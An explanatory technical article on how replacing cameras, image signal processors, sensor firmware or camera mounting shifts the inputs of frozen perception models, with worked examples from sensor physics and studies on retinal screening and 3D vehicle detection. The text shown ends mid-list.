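# Input shift from replacing cameras, image signal processors or sensor firmware

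## What a model receives from a sensor, and what a replacement changes

A perception model is a program that has learned from labelled examples to turn sensor data into a judgement, such as a box around a pedestrian or a suspicion score for a mammogram. Its input is a set of numbers produced by a chain of hardware and software that runs from the lens to the model. When a hospital buys a new retinal camera, or a manufacturer sends out new firmware (the software stored in a device that controls how it measures and processes its signal), the same scene reaches the model as different numbers. This is an input shift, a change in the statistical distribution of the data a model receives while the task and the correct answers stay the same. Accuracy may drop, usually without an error message.

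The problem has no settled name. Engineers call it dataset drift or domain shift. In medicine the usual term is acquisition shift, which *RadEdit* (2023) defines as the result of using different scanners (manufacturer, hardware and software) or different imaging protocols. Software belongs in that definition because an update to a breast-screening machine can change its images even if the machine is not replaced.

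### From the scene to the network

When a camera behind a car's windscreen films a pedestrian about to cross a street at dusk, light reflects off the pedestrian's coat, passes through the lens and lands on the image sensor. The sensor collects electric charge during the exposure. According to *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), an amplifier then strengthens that signal and feeds it to an analog-to-digital converter, which turns it into whole numbers. The resulting grid of numbers is the raw image, which contains some random error, called sensor noise.

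On most colour sensors, each pixel sits under a single red, green or blue filter, so a raw image lacks two of the three colour values at each pixel. An image signal processor (ISP) fills them in, balances the colours, suppresses noise, and adjusts sharpness and contrast. In a car, the ISP can be inside the sensor, on its own chip or within the vehicle's main processor (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019, *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception*). If a replacement sensor has a built-in ISP, the ISP changes too.

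The device then often compresses the picture, for instance as a JPEG file, which discards some detail. A decoder later turns the file back into pixels, and another routine resizes the picture to the dimensions the network needs (224 by 224 pixels for many image classifiers). The network receives the resulting array.

Several parties are involved in this chain. In the table below, the operator is whoever uses the finished system, such as a hospital or a taxi fleet.

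| Link | Effect on the data | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Field of view, sharpness, darkening towards the edges | Equipment maker; operator, by buying other cameras |
| Image sensor | Raw readings and their noise | Equipment maker; operator, by buying other cameras |
| Sensor firmware | Exposure time, amplification | Equipment maker, through an update |
| ISP | Colour, contrast, sharpness, smoothness | Equipment maker or its chip supplier |
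| Compression | Loss of fine detail | Equipment maker; operator, through settings |
| Decoding and resizing | Small changes in pixel values | Model developer; supplier of the computing hardware |
| Network | The prediction itself | Model developer |

The developer controls only the bottom of the table. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, cite reports that even phones of the same model can contain different ISPs, and they know of no phone that gives outside programmers direct access to its full ISP pipeline. Developers have just as little control over firmware, though its settings can greatly affect a model's performance. In the experiments of *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), choosing sensor settings to suit the model made up for up to a fifty-fold difference in model size. Ordinary auto-exposure is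 instead designed to produce pictures that people like.

The last steps, decoding and resizing the image, can also affect accuracy. A JPEG file stores frequency components, which a decoder must convert back into pixels. The standard does not require all decoders to produce identical pixels, and some libraries use a faster approximate conversion. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark from researchers at SenseTime, Yale and Beihang University, measured the effect by training models with one set of routines and swapping the routines at test time without changing the weights. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, scored 76.4% on the ImageNet test. A different decoder lowered that score by about 1 percentage point on average, and a different resizing method lowered it by up to 1.7. Changing the resizing method lowered the score of a tiny model meant for microcontrollers by as much as 9.3 points.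 Changing the decoder barely affected object detectors, but they were more sensitive to resizing than the classifiers were, so a result for one step and one task is a poor guide to another.

Cidon and colleagues loaded identical stored photographs onto five phones to test whether the processors changed a model's predictions. Two phones, a Huawei and a Xiaomi, disagreed with the other three on 0.64% of the images. The cause was JPEG decoding, which produced different pictures from the same files. The disagreement disappeared when the team used PNG files, a lossless format.

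Lidar data goes through similar steps. The lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and its firmware determines which reflections count as points and assigns each point a distance and brightness. Software gathers the points of one scan into a point cloud, usually sorts them into a grid, and passes the result to the network. A new lidar or a firmware update can therefore change how many points a pedestrian produces and how bright they are.

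### One scene, two inputs

Write s for a scene, y for the correct answer about it, f for the network, and g for everything in the chain before the network. The model receives x = g(s) and outputs f(g(s)). A replacement changes g to g′, so the same scene now arrives as x′ = g′(s). The pedestrian is still there, y is what it was, and f has the same weights. Only the inputs have moved. (Because of noise, g does not give exactly the same x twice. Strictly, it stands for a probability distribution over inputs, given the scene.)

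Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, implemented part of this formula in code. They wrote the processing after the raw image as an explicit function that an engineer can swap. They applied twelve processing configurations to 1,488 calibrated raw recordings, taken with microscopes and drones, to produce 17,856 pictures. Any difference in a model's output between two pictures made from the same recording therefore comes from the processing. Their framework leaves out the lens, the colour filters and the sensor, which are harder to swap in software.

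Authors disagree about how to file this kind of change. The standard definition of covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives it, has two parts:

P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x), and P_old(y | x) = P_new(y | x)

Some inputs become more or less common, but the answer for any given input stays the same. That paper lists scanner differences as a usual cause. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, likewise counts a changed mapping from reality to image as a subcategory of covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) separates the two and uses "acquisition shift" only for a change in P(x | z), where z is the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

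The separation is safer, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old ISP renders the pedestrian's dark coat at brightness 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the road behind it at 60. A new ISP brightens the shadows by 20, so the coat is now at 60 and the road at 80. A patch of brightness 60, which used to be road, is now coat. The correct answer for the scene has not changed, but the correct answer for those pixel values has, so the second half of the covariate-shift definition fails.

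In the same case, subtracting 20 from every pixel restores the old input exactly. But if the new ISP had instead rendered both the coat and the road at 60, no later step could distinguish them from brightness alone.

### Why the change can be silent

Image-loading software checks properties such as file format, dimensions and data type. JPEG files from a new camera pass these checks if they have the same dimensions as the old camera's files, and the network can process any array of the right shape. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) uses the term "silent errors" for such cases, in which the evaluation finishes but some predictions are wrong.

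A person looking at the picture would also struggle to notice the change. According to Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, manufacturers generally tune ISPs for human viewers, mostly by subjective choice, and the image varies with who did the tuning. Two tunings can both look right and still differ in every pixel. The system can't detect the change from its own mistakes either because, as Castro and colleagues point out, images in real use come without correct answers.

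Cidon and colleagues measured this in their phone experiment. They fixed five phones to a mount in front of a computer screen in a darkened room, displayed 1,537 pictures of objects such as bottles and backpacks, and photographed each from five angles. One classifier, MobileNetV2, labelled all the photos with the same weights. Its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the images it labelled at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly. Comparing average accuracy would have missed most of that. For example, if a new camera fixes 75 errors in 1,000 images and introduces 75 others, accuracy stays the same even though 150 answers have changed.

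The figure should be discounted somewhat, because the phones photographed a screen rather than real objects, and because five phones have more chances to disagree than the two cameras in a replacement. Hardware differences also don't explain all of the instability. The model labeled two shots from the same Samsung phone, taken a second apart without anyone touching it, "bubble" and "water bottle". But disagreement within one phone was much lower than disagreement across phones. Most of the images whose labels changed were ones on which the model already had low confidence.

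### What a held-out test guarantees

Developers usually set aside part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part the model has never met. That measurement comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let a test contain n independent frames, let ê be the share the model gets wrong, and let e be the true error rate over all the scenes from which the frames came. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

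P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000, t is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. A model that gets 8% of 10,000 test frames wrong therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error between about 6.6% and 9.4%. This margin does not depend on the size of the network or the distribution of scenes.

The conditions are stricter than they look. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 10,000 frames in under six minutes, and neighbouring frames are near-copies. If the test set consists of 200 separate street scenes with 50 frames each, the safe value of n is 200, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 9.6 points. Developers also tend to reuse a test set while they improve the model. Castro and colleagues warn that this leaks information from the test set into training and makes the reported performance unrealistic.

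Every test frame was some g(s), so even a perfect test only gives information about e, the error rate for scenes that arrive through g. None of the 10,000 frames came through g′, so the error rate through g′ could be lower than 6.6% or higher than 50% without contradicting the inequality. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, makes the same point. It calls checking that inputs fit the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data".

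Testing on 10,000 new independent frames through g′ restores the guarantee but requires new labels. A paired recording, in which the old and new sensors record the same scenes at the same time, gives a weaker guarantee without labels. Replacing the sensor can change the classifier's error rate only through scenes where its answer changes, so the error rates through g and g′ differ by at most the share of scenes on which the two answers disagree. If they disagree on 1% of scenes, the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point, but at 15% the bound is too loose to be very useful.

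### Measures of performance

An error rate per frame suits a classifier, which gives one answer per frame. A detector may have to find a dozen cars in one frame, and it returns boxes, each with a confidence score. Each box is compared with the box a human annotator drew, and their overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as a true positive when this ratio passes a set value, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so a detector that finds 80 of 100 pedestrians has a recall of 0.80. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives.

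Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. The average precision for one class of object is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all confidence levels. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Hoeffding's inequality in the form above does not apply to mAP, because mAP is not an average of per-frame scores.

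Screening models give each case a score, and the output counts as positive if the score is above the decision threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It measures how well the scores rank cases, regardless of the threshold, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If new equipment added the same amount to every score, the AUC would stay the same, but the number of positives at a fixed threshold would rise. In breast screening, "recall rate" means the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back for further tests, and is unrelated to detection recall.

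### Frozen and retrained models

A frozen model keeps its trained weights when the hardware feeding it changes. A retrained model has learned at least partly from data produced by the new hardware. Published camera comparisons sometimes report results for a frozen model and sometimes for a retrained one. A better sensor may make a retrained model more accurate than it was with the old sensor, but make the frozen model less accurate.

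*SysNoise* tested how a change in image resizing affects accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained with smooth (bilinear) resizing scored 76.6% on pictures resized the same way. Without retraining, it scored 72.2% on pictures resized by a cruder method that copies the nearest pixel. A second ResNet-50, trained on the cruder pictures from the start, scored 76.0% on them. So about 0.6 points of the 4.4-point loss came from the cruder method itself, and the remaining 3.8 came from the mismatch between training and use, which retraining removed.

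Retraining for new equipment can reduce accuracy on images from old equipment that is still in service. The model trained on the cruder pictures scored 74.9% on the smooth ones, below the original model's 76.6%. Training on a random mix of resizing methods avoided most of this loss, with scores of 76.2% on smooth pictures and 75.9% on crude ones.

Making a model's answers consistent across real devices requires real recordings, but perhaps not many. Cidon and colleagues continued training their classifier on Samsung photos, and its answers on Samsung and iPhone photos of the same objects conflicted in 7.2% of cases. Adding the matching iPhone photos, with a penalty for treating the two versions differently, reduced conflicts to 3.9%. With only ten iPhone photos per class, the rate was 4.2%.

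## Replacing the image sensor

A replacement camera often contains a different image sensor. Besides resolution, sensors differ in pixel size, the share of light their pixels turn into charge, the amount of charge each pixel can hold, and electronic noise. They also differ in their colour filters and in how they capture scenes with both deep shadow and bright sun. These differences change the raw image before the ISP processes it, and a simple physical model predicts much of the change.

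### The linear camera model

The European Machine Vision Association maintains a standard, EMVA 1288, for measuring sensors. For sensors whose output grows in proportion to the light, EMVA (2021) describes a pixel with a few numbers. On average, μ photons (particles of light) hit the pixel during the exposure. The pixel turns a fraction of them, the quantum efficiency (QE), into electrons:

signal = QE × μ

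Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons varies from frame to frame even if nothing in the scene moves. The variance of this "shot noise" equals the signal. The electronics add read noise, whose standard deviation r is the same at every brightness. Variances of independent noise sources add up, so

noise = √(signal + r²)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal divided by the noise. The standard also has a small term for rounding to whole numbers, which makes little difference here. The amplifier's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the signal, scales signal and noise alike, so it hardly affects the SNR but changes the numbers that reach the network.

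Suppose a camera gets a new sensor but keeps the same lens and exposure time. The old sensor has 3.0 µm pixels, a QE of 0.5 and read noise of 5 electrons. The new one has 2.1 µm pixels, a QE of 0.8 and read noise of 2 electrons. Each new pixel has 0.49 times the area of an old one, so it collects 49 photons for every 100 the old one collected.

- Old sensor: signal 0.5 × 100 = 50, noise √(50 + 25) = 8.7, SNR 5.8
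- New sensor: signal 0.8 × 49 = 39, noise √(39 + 4) = 6.6, SNR 6.0

Someone comparing SNRs would call the two sensors equivalent. But at equal gain the average pixel value has dropped by 22% and the random variation around it by 24%. The SNRs also agree only near this light level:

| Photons per old pixel | Old signal | Old noise | Old SNR | New signal | New noise | New SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
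| 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 39 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 392 | 19.9 | 19.7 |

Multiplying the new sensor's output by 1.28 would restore the old average at every light level, but not the old noise. The noise would be 3.6 instead of 5.5 in the darkest row and 25.4 instead of 22.9 in the brightest. Shadows would be smoother than any in the frozen model's training data, and bright areas would be grainier.

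Shrinking the new image to the old resolution doesn't restore the old statistics either. About two new pixels cover the area of one old pixel. Together they collect 80 electrons with a noise of 9.4 electrons, for an SNR of 8.5, so the shrunken image is cleaner than the training data. Only testing can show whether that hurts a given network.

Engineers can measure these differences before recording any street scenes. EMVA's method takes two images of a uniformly lit surface at each of many exposure levels. Subtracting one image from the other removes the fixed differences between pixels and leaves the random noise. The variance of that noise forms a straight line when plotted against the average pixel value. The line's slope gives the gain and its offset gives the read noise, so two sensors with different lines will produce different images.

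At the bright end, the limit is the full-well capacity, the number of electrons a pixel can physically hold. EMVA distinguishes it from the saturation capacity, which is usually lower because the digital output hits its maximum first. Suppose the old sensor saturates at 10,000 electrons and the new one at 5,000. Dynamic range is the exposure at saturation divided by the exposure at which the SNR equals 1, and for this second quantity the standard gives

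μ_min = (√(r² + ¼) + ½) / QE

The old sensor covers 11 to 20,000 photons per pixel and the new one 3.2 to 6,250, so their dynamic ranges are almost equal, at about 1,800 and 1,950. Measured on the same patch of light, however, the old sensor covers 11 to 20,000 photons and the new one 6.5 to 12,800. A sunlit white van at 15,000 photons keeps its detail on the old sensor but becomes a flat patch of maximum values on the new one, and later processing cannot recover the detail.

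The model applies only to raw data. Filling in missing colours, suppressing noise and sharpening all correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels, which breaks the standard's assumptions. Differences between the sensors remain after the ISP, but they no longer follow these formulas.

### Colour filters, bit depth and high dynamic range

Sensors differ in how their quantum efficiency varies with wavelength and in which bands their colour filters pass, so two paints that look identical to one sensor can differ on another. A fixed colour correction can't fully undo this. Some car cameras don't record ordinary colour. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) describes an automotive sensor sold in monochrome, in the usual red-green-blue pattern, and in a pattern of one red and three clear pixels. The red-and-clear version has no separate green or blue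 reading for a network to use.

Bit depth determines how finely the sensor divides its range. A 10-bit sensor outputs values from 0 to 1,023, and a 12-bit sensor outputs values from 0 to 4,095. If the software still divides by 4,095 after a switch from 12 to 10 bits, every image will be about a quarter as bright as it should be, with no error message.

High-dynamic-range sensors often combine several exposures. Liu and colleagues simulated one that takes frames of 12 ms, 0.12 ms and 12 µs. For each pixel, it keeps the highest unsaturated reading and adjusts it for exposure time. This extends the range by two orders of magnitude, but SNR drops at the brightness where the sensor switches to a shorter frame. On the invented old sensor, a pixel just below saturation in the long frame has an SNR of 100. A slightly brighter pixel has an SNR of 8.9 because its value comes from the 0.12 ms frame,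 which collected only 100 electrons. A replacement sensor with different exposure times has this drop at another brightness, perhaps that of skin or road markings.

### Simulated cameras

Measuring how much these properties matter for detection is hard with real hardware, because someone would have to build each camera, drive it around and label its images. Liu and colleagues simulated the scenes and cameras instead. They generated about 5,000 city scenes, traced the light through a model of a wide-angle lens, and computed what sensors with pixels between 1.5 and 6 µm would record. All the sensors had the same area, so those with smaller pixels had more of them. For each camera they trained a separate detector from scratch on 3,000 images and tested it on 750.

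The distance at which average precision for cars falls to 0.5 ranged from 55 m to 110 m across the cameras. Cameras with smaller pixels did better, probably because a distant car then covers more pixels.

Exposure time also affected detection distance. In bright scenes (500 lux at the sensor), the best exposure time, 0.12 ms, gave a distance of about 140 m, against 125 m for a much longer exposure and 100 m for a much shorter one. In dim scenes (10 lux), the best exposure gave about 130 m, and poorly chosen ones gave 35 m or less. A method that set the exposure from the middle of the picture did as well overall as combining three exposures, but in one scene a shiny white car in the centre caused a very short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shade.

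These figures are for retrained models, each trained on data from its own camera. In daylight, networks trained on raw sensor data performed as well as those trained on processed images. A network switched from one to the other without retraining would probably perform poorly.

### One sensor, many settings

Experiments with frozen models have mostly changed a camera's settings instead of its sensor. The effects overlap because a shorter exposure, like a smaller pixel, collects fewer photons, and higher gain amplifies noise. A replacement sensor usually also comes with different automatic exposure.

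In an early example, *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, Wu and Tsotsos (2017) photographed five kinds of object at seven light levels with 64 combinations of shutter speed and gain, 2,240 images in all, and ran four existing detectors on them without retraining. At any given light level, each detector worked with only some combinations, and the best ones differed between detectors. Choosing settings from a table of past results instead of relying on auto-exposure raised the mAP of one neural detector, SPP-net, from 0.63 to as much as 0.69. Another, R-CNN, did not improve (0.61 with auto-exposure, 0.60 at best with the table). Each combination had only five images at each light level, so the fine detail of these results is mostly noise.

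Training data may explain part of the pattern. Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019), in *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, looked up the camera settings of photos in COCO, a standard collection for training detectors. Settings were available for about 59% of the training photos, and nearly 90% of those had short exposures and low to moderate sensitivity. Four newer detectors trained on COCO performed steadily at those settings and erratically at others. The researchers concede that the rare settings also have few test images, so sensor bias may not be the whole explanation.

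Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed pictures on a screen in a darkened room and photographed them with one camera under many combinations of sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, with the room lights on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. A frozen ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original files correctly. Its accuracy was 32.2% on photos taken with auto-exposure, 50.2% across all manual settings, and 80.1% on the best manual setting. The researchers picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test images, so 80.1% is an upper limit for a fixed setting. The low accuracy under auto-exposure may partly come from photographing a glowing screen in a dark room. Larger models lost less accuracy. DINOv2-g, with 1.1 billion parameters, fell only from 94.7% to 84.3% under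 auto-exposure.

Developers often try to prepare a model for such changes by distorting training images in software. Baek and colleagues found that this helped against software distortions but not against real ones. Training with heavy software distortion raised ResNet-50's score on artificially corrupted images from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its score on ImageNet-ES, which tests real distortions, fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. When they left out the software distortions and replaced half of the training images with real photos taken at varied settings, the ImageNet-ES score rose to 55.8%.

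The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and adjust the camera. The method in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* photographs each scene with up to 27 settings and keeps the picture on which the frozen model is most confident. On ImageNet-ES, this raised ResNet-50's score from 32.1% under auto-exposure to 78.6%. On a second dataset, made of photos of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, the score rose from 17.6% to 43.3%, still half of what the model achieves on the original files. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a later study of the same idea for models that combine images and text, describes the second dataset as more realistic.

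Capturing 27 photos also took 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Limiting the choice to the quickest shots cut this to 0.16 seconds. This limit barely reduced the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet-ES, but on the printed pictures its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. The researchers acknowledge the risk that a confidently wrong model will pick the wrong photo.

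### Frozen models on a different camera

Studies that move a model between two real cameras are rarer. *UniISP* (2026) tested a learned ISP that feeds a detector, using 14-bit raw photos taken outdoors in low light, 3,200 from a Sony RX100 VII and 4,000 from a Nikon D750. Trained only on the Sony photos, the system scored 32.1 mAP on the Nikon photos, 2.1 points below a simpler baseline trained on Nikon data. The system beat that baseline when it was trained on Nikon photos itself, so the switch from Sony to Nikon must have lowered its score by more than 2.1 points.

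In the public Hamburg2 dataset, a FLIR and an InfraTec thermal camera filmed the same drones at the same time. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) treats the two cameras as separate domains for training and testing. The cameras differ in resolution, optics and processing as well as in sensor, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing the whole camera. Across the study's datasets, which also include footage from other cameras and places, generalisation was strongly asymmetric. A detector could generalise well from one dataset to another but badly in the reverse direction, so each direction needs its own test.

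Lenhard and colleagues also explain why correcting thermal images afterwards is difficult. Thermal cameras typically compress 12- to 16-bit readings to 8 bits, and most adapt the conversion to each frame. Unless the manufacturer documents the conversion, the original readings generally can't be recovered.

### Retinal camera brands

Clinics screen for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, by photographing the retina with cameras from many manufacturers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Residual-CycleGAN based Camera Adaptation for Robust Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, measured how a change of camera brand affects a model. They sorted the images of EyePACS, a large public dataset, into five brands, trained a ResNet-50 on brand A and tested it unchanged on all five. They scored it with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with human graders on a five-step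 severity scale and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Camera brand | Frozen model | Residual-CycleGAN | Ordinary CycleGAN | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training brand) | 0.877 | – | – | – |
| B | 0.743 | 0.740 | 0.782 | 0.764 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.806 |
| D | 0.737 | 0.781 | 0.754 | 0.695 |
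| E | 0.796 | 0.804 | 0.729 | 0.780 |

The frozen model's score fell by between 0.066 and 0.140. On a private set of 55,326 images from more than 20 Chinese hospitals, its AUC was 0.971 on the training brand and dropped most on two of the four other brands.

Yang and colleagues suggest two causes, sharpness and colour. Sharpness helps tell hard exudates (fatty deposits left by leaking vessels) from drusen, which are a sign of a different disease. A shift in colour can make a speck of dust look like a small haemorrhage. Sharpness and colour both depend on the camera's processing as well as its sensor.

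Some of the drop comes from the patients rather than the camera, since different brands were used on different patients. In the private test data, 31% of images from the training brand showed disease serious enough for referral, compared with 65% from another brand. AUC depends on how severe the cases are but not on that share, while kappa depends on both.

Residual-CycleGAN, their remedy, translates an image from the new camera into the style of the old one before the frozen classifier receives it. A network G computes a correction, which the method adds to the image b:

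b_A = b + G(b)

Training G requires images from both cameras, but they don't have to be matched pairs, and the new camera's images don't need diagnoses. A second network learns to distinguish translated images from real brand-A images, while G learns to produce translations that the second network mistakes for real ones. Two further penalties limit how much G changes an image. The first requires that translating an image to the other brand and back return roughly the original, and the second that an image already in brand-A style hardly change. The second network classifies images using their colour distribution, the colour fringes that lenses leave, and features from the disease classifier.

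Averaged over the four brands, the translation recovered about a fifth of the lost kappa. It recovered 62% for brand C, 31% for D, 10% for E and nothing for B. Ordinary CycleGAN, which generates the whole image instead of a correction, worsened performance on C and E. Yang and colleagues credit their additive design with keeping the network from adding lesions that do not exist. DANN, which retrains the classifier to ignore differences between cameras, helped only on B. Training the translator took about 80 hours on four graphics processors for each new EyePACS brand.

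Yang and colleagues cite two teams that avoided the problem from the start. One restricted its screening system to a single camera model, and the other, led by Google, collected training images from most major camera brands. The Google-led team reported AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990, though with a different network and different test data.

### Tesla's move to 5-megapixel cameras

In 2023 Tesla began mass-producing cars with 5-megapixel cameras instead of 1.2-megapixel ones, along with a new computer, which it calls Hardware 4 or AI4. In late 2024, Tesla's release notes for version 13 of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software listed full-resolution video from the new cameras, neural networks designed for the new computer, 4.2 times as much training data, and five times as much computing power for training.

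Tesla therefore retrained its networks for the new sensors. Several other things changed in the same release, so any difference in driving between the two generations of car reflects all of these changes. Two tests would separate the effects of the computer and the cameras. Running the same network on the same recorded video on both computers would show the computer's effect. Processing paired recordings from the old and new cameras on one computer would show the cameras' effect, if both cover the same field of view.

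## Changing the field of view, mounting or frame rate

A replacement camera usually also changes the geometry of the picture. It may have a longer lens, sit higher on the vehicle, point at a different angle or deliver more frames per second. Even behind the old lens, a new sensor with smaller pixels spreads the same car over more of them. These properties and the number of cameras make up the vehicle's sensor rig.

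A model that only marks cars in the picture tolerates many of these changes, since a car 75 pixels tall is as recognisable as one 50 pixels tall. A 3D detector also has to output the car's distance in metres. Given a single image, it can only estimate this distance from cues such as the car's size and position in the picture, both of which depend on the camera.

### Focal length and apparent distance

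For an ideal pinhole camera,

image height = focal length × object height / distance

An object's height in the image, in pixels, is its real height times the focal length in pixels (the physical focal length divided by the width of a pixel), divided by its distance. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away as 1,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 50 pixels tall. If the replacement has a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the same car is 75 pixels tall. In the frozen model's training data, a car 75 pixels tall was 1,000 × 1.5 / 75 = 20 m away, so the model places this one 10 m too near.

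The car's appearance doesn't reveal the mistake, because an object looks the same size at twice the distance if the focal length is also doubled (*Metric3D*, 2023). Correcting the estimate therefore requires information from outside the image. *What the Averages Hide* (2026), a study of models that estimate distance from one picture, describes two ways to do this. Metric3D-v2 predicts the distance for a standard camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and software then multiplies the result by the real focal length divided by 1,000. In the example, that gives 20 × 1.5 = 30 m. DepthVLM instead resizes the image by the inverse factor, so the car is 50 pixels tall again, but this discards the extra detail that a longer lens provides.

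Differences of this size are common. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) compares two public driving datasets by the ratio of twice the focal length to the image height, which is 3.82 for KITTI and 2.82 for nuScenes. In images of equal height, the same car at the same distance therefore looks 35% taller in KITTI.

The focal length also has to be accurate. Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, resized KITTI images to imitate other lenses and then gave detectors slightly wrong focal lengths. The average precision of an existing detector, MonoCoP, fell from 22.5 with the correct value of 750 pixels to 15.4 when the value was off by 15 pixels (2%). Part of the drop comes from the strict scoring, which requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least 0.7 (intersection over union). For a car 4 m long and 35 m away, a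 2% distance error moves the box 0.7 m, which by itself reduces the overlap to 3.3 / 4.7 = 0.70. The focal length on a camera's data sheet may therefore not be accurate enough, and each replacement needs its own calibration.

Zhang and colleagues' detector, MonoIA, uses a language model's description of how each focal length affects an image, encoded as numbers. Its score fell less, from 24.1 to 19.0. At a focal length of 1,400 pixels, outside the 700 to 1,300 range of its training images, it scored 17.0 even when given the correct focal length.

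### Camera height

A camera's height changes a second distance cue. On a flat road, with the camera level,

rows below the horizon = focal length × camera height / distance

In the image from a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 30 m away touches the road 50 rows below the horizon. Raising the camera by 0.76 m, to roughly the height of one mounted on a truck, increases this to 75 rows. A model that estimated distance only from the number of rows would then place the car about 20 m away.

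Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, measured the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained a detector, GUP Net, with a camera at car height and tested it at other heights. Its average precision was 53.8 at the original height, 7.2 with the camera 0.76 m higher and 9.5 with it 0.70 m lower. The average distance errors were only about 0.6 m, far smaller than in the invented example, so the network must also use other cues. The scores fell this far partly because the required overlap was strict, at 0.7. With a required overlap of 0.5, raising the camera lowered the score from 76.5 to 41.0. When the researchers replaced the predicted positions with the true ones, the score at the raised height recovered to 80.7, so position errors caused nearly all of the loss.

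CHARM3R's remedy is to average two distance estimates. The network's usual estimate is too short when the camera moves up. The second, calculated from the camera's known height and the point where the car meets the road, was too long in the paper's tests. Averaging them improved results at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%. The paper's proof that the second estimate is too long is doubtful, though, because it drops a term comparable to one it keeps. With that term restored, the formula gives the exact distance on a flat road. The overestimate in the tests must have another cause, perhaps errors in locating the point of contact.

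Height is also harder to correct in the image than focal length or angle. If a camera only rotates or zooms, its viewpoint stays the same, so software can rearrange the pixels into the picture the old camera would have taken, except for areas outside the new camera's view. If the camera moves, near objects shift more than far ones, and some surfaces appear or disappear. Rearranging the pixels correctly would require knowing the distance to every object, which is what the detector is meant to estimate.

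Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *CoIn3D* that in systems with several cameras, the number of cameras and the overlap between their views also affect how a network combines those views.

### Three real rigs without retraining

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Toyota North America and the University of North Texas tried to move published detectors to new vehicles without changing their weights. They call their method Released-to-Real. Most of their tests used two detectors with public weights trained on nuScenes, whose vehicles carry six cameras mounted 1.50 to 1.59 m high. The new rigs, A, B and C, had one, four and five cameras at 1.73 to 1.82 m, and most of these cameras had a wider field of view. The detectors were trained on frames half a second apart, while the new rigs recorded ten frames per second.

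The StreamPETR detector had the largest losses. It adds information about each pixel's viewing direction to the image features and keeps a memory of objects from earlier frames. On rig C its vehicle mAP was 0.041, although it had the correct calibration for the new cameras. This version of mAP counts a detection as correct if its centre, seen from above, lies within a set distance of the true centre, and averages the results over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

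To find out why the calibration was not enough, Zhu and colleagues changed one input at a time while keeping the scene and the weights fixed. In one test, they gave the network images with no meaningful content, either random noise or real photos with scrambled layouts. The resulting features still formed a pattern that depended mainly on the image row, because the weights had encoded where things appear in pictures from the old cameras.

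A second group of probes varied the time between frames. The other detector, Sparse4D v3, updates an object's speed by dividing its apparent movement by the time since the last update. A 5 cm position error therefore looks like a speed of 0.1 m/s over half a second, but 0.5 m/s over a tenth of a second. At ten frames per second, the detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s. Updating every half second removed this false motion.

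The method then makes three corrections:

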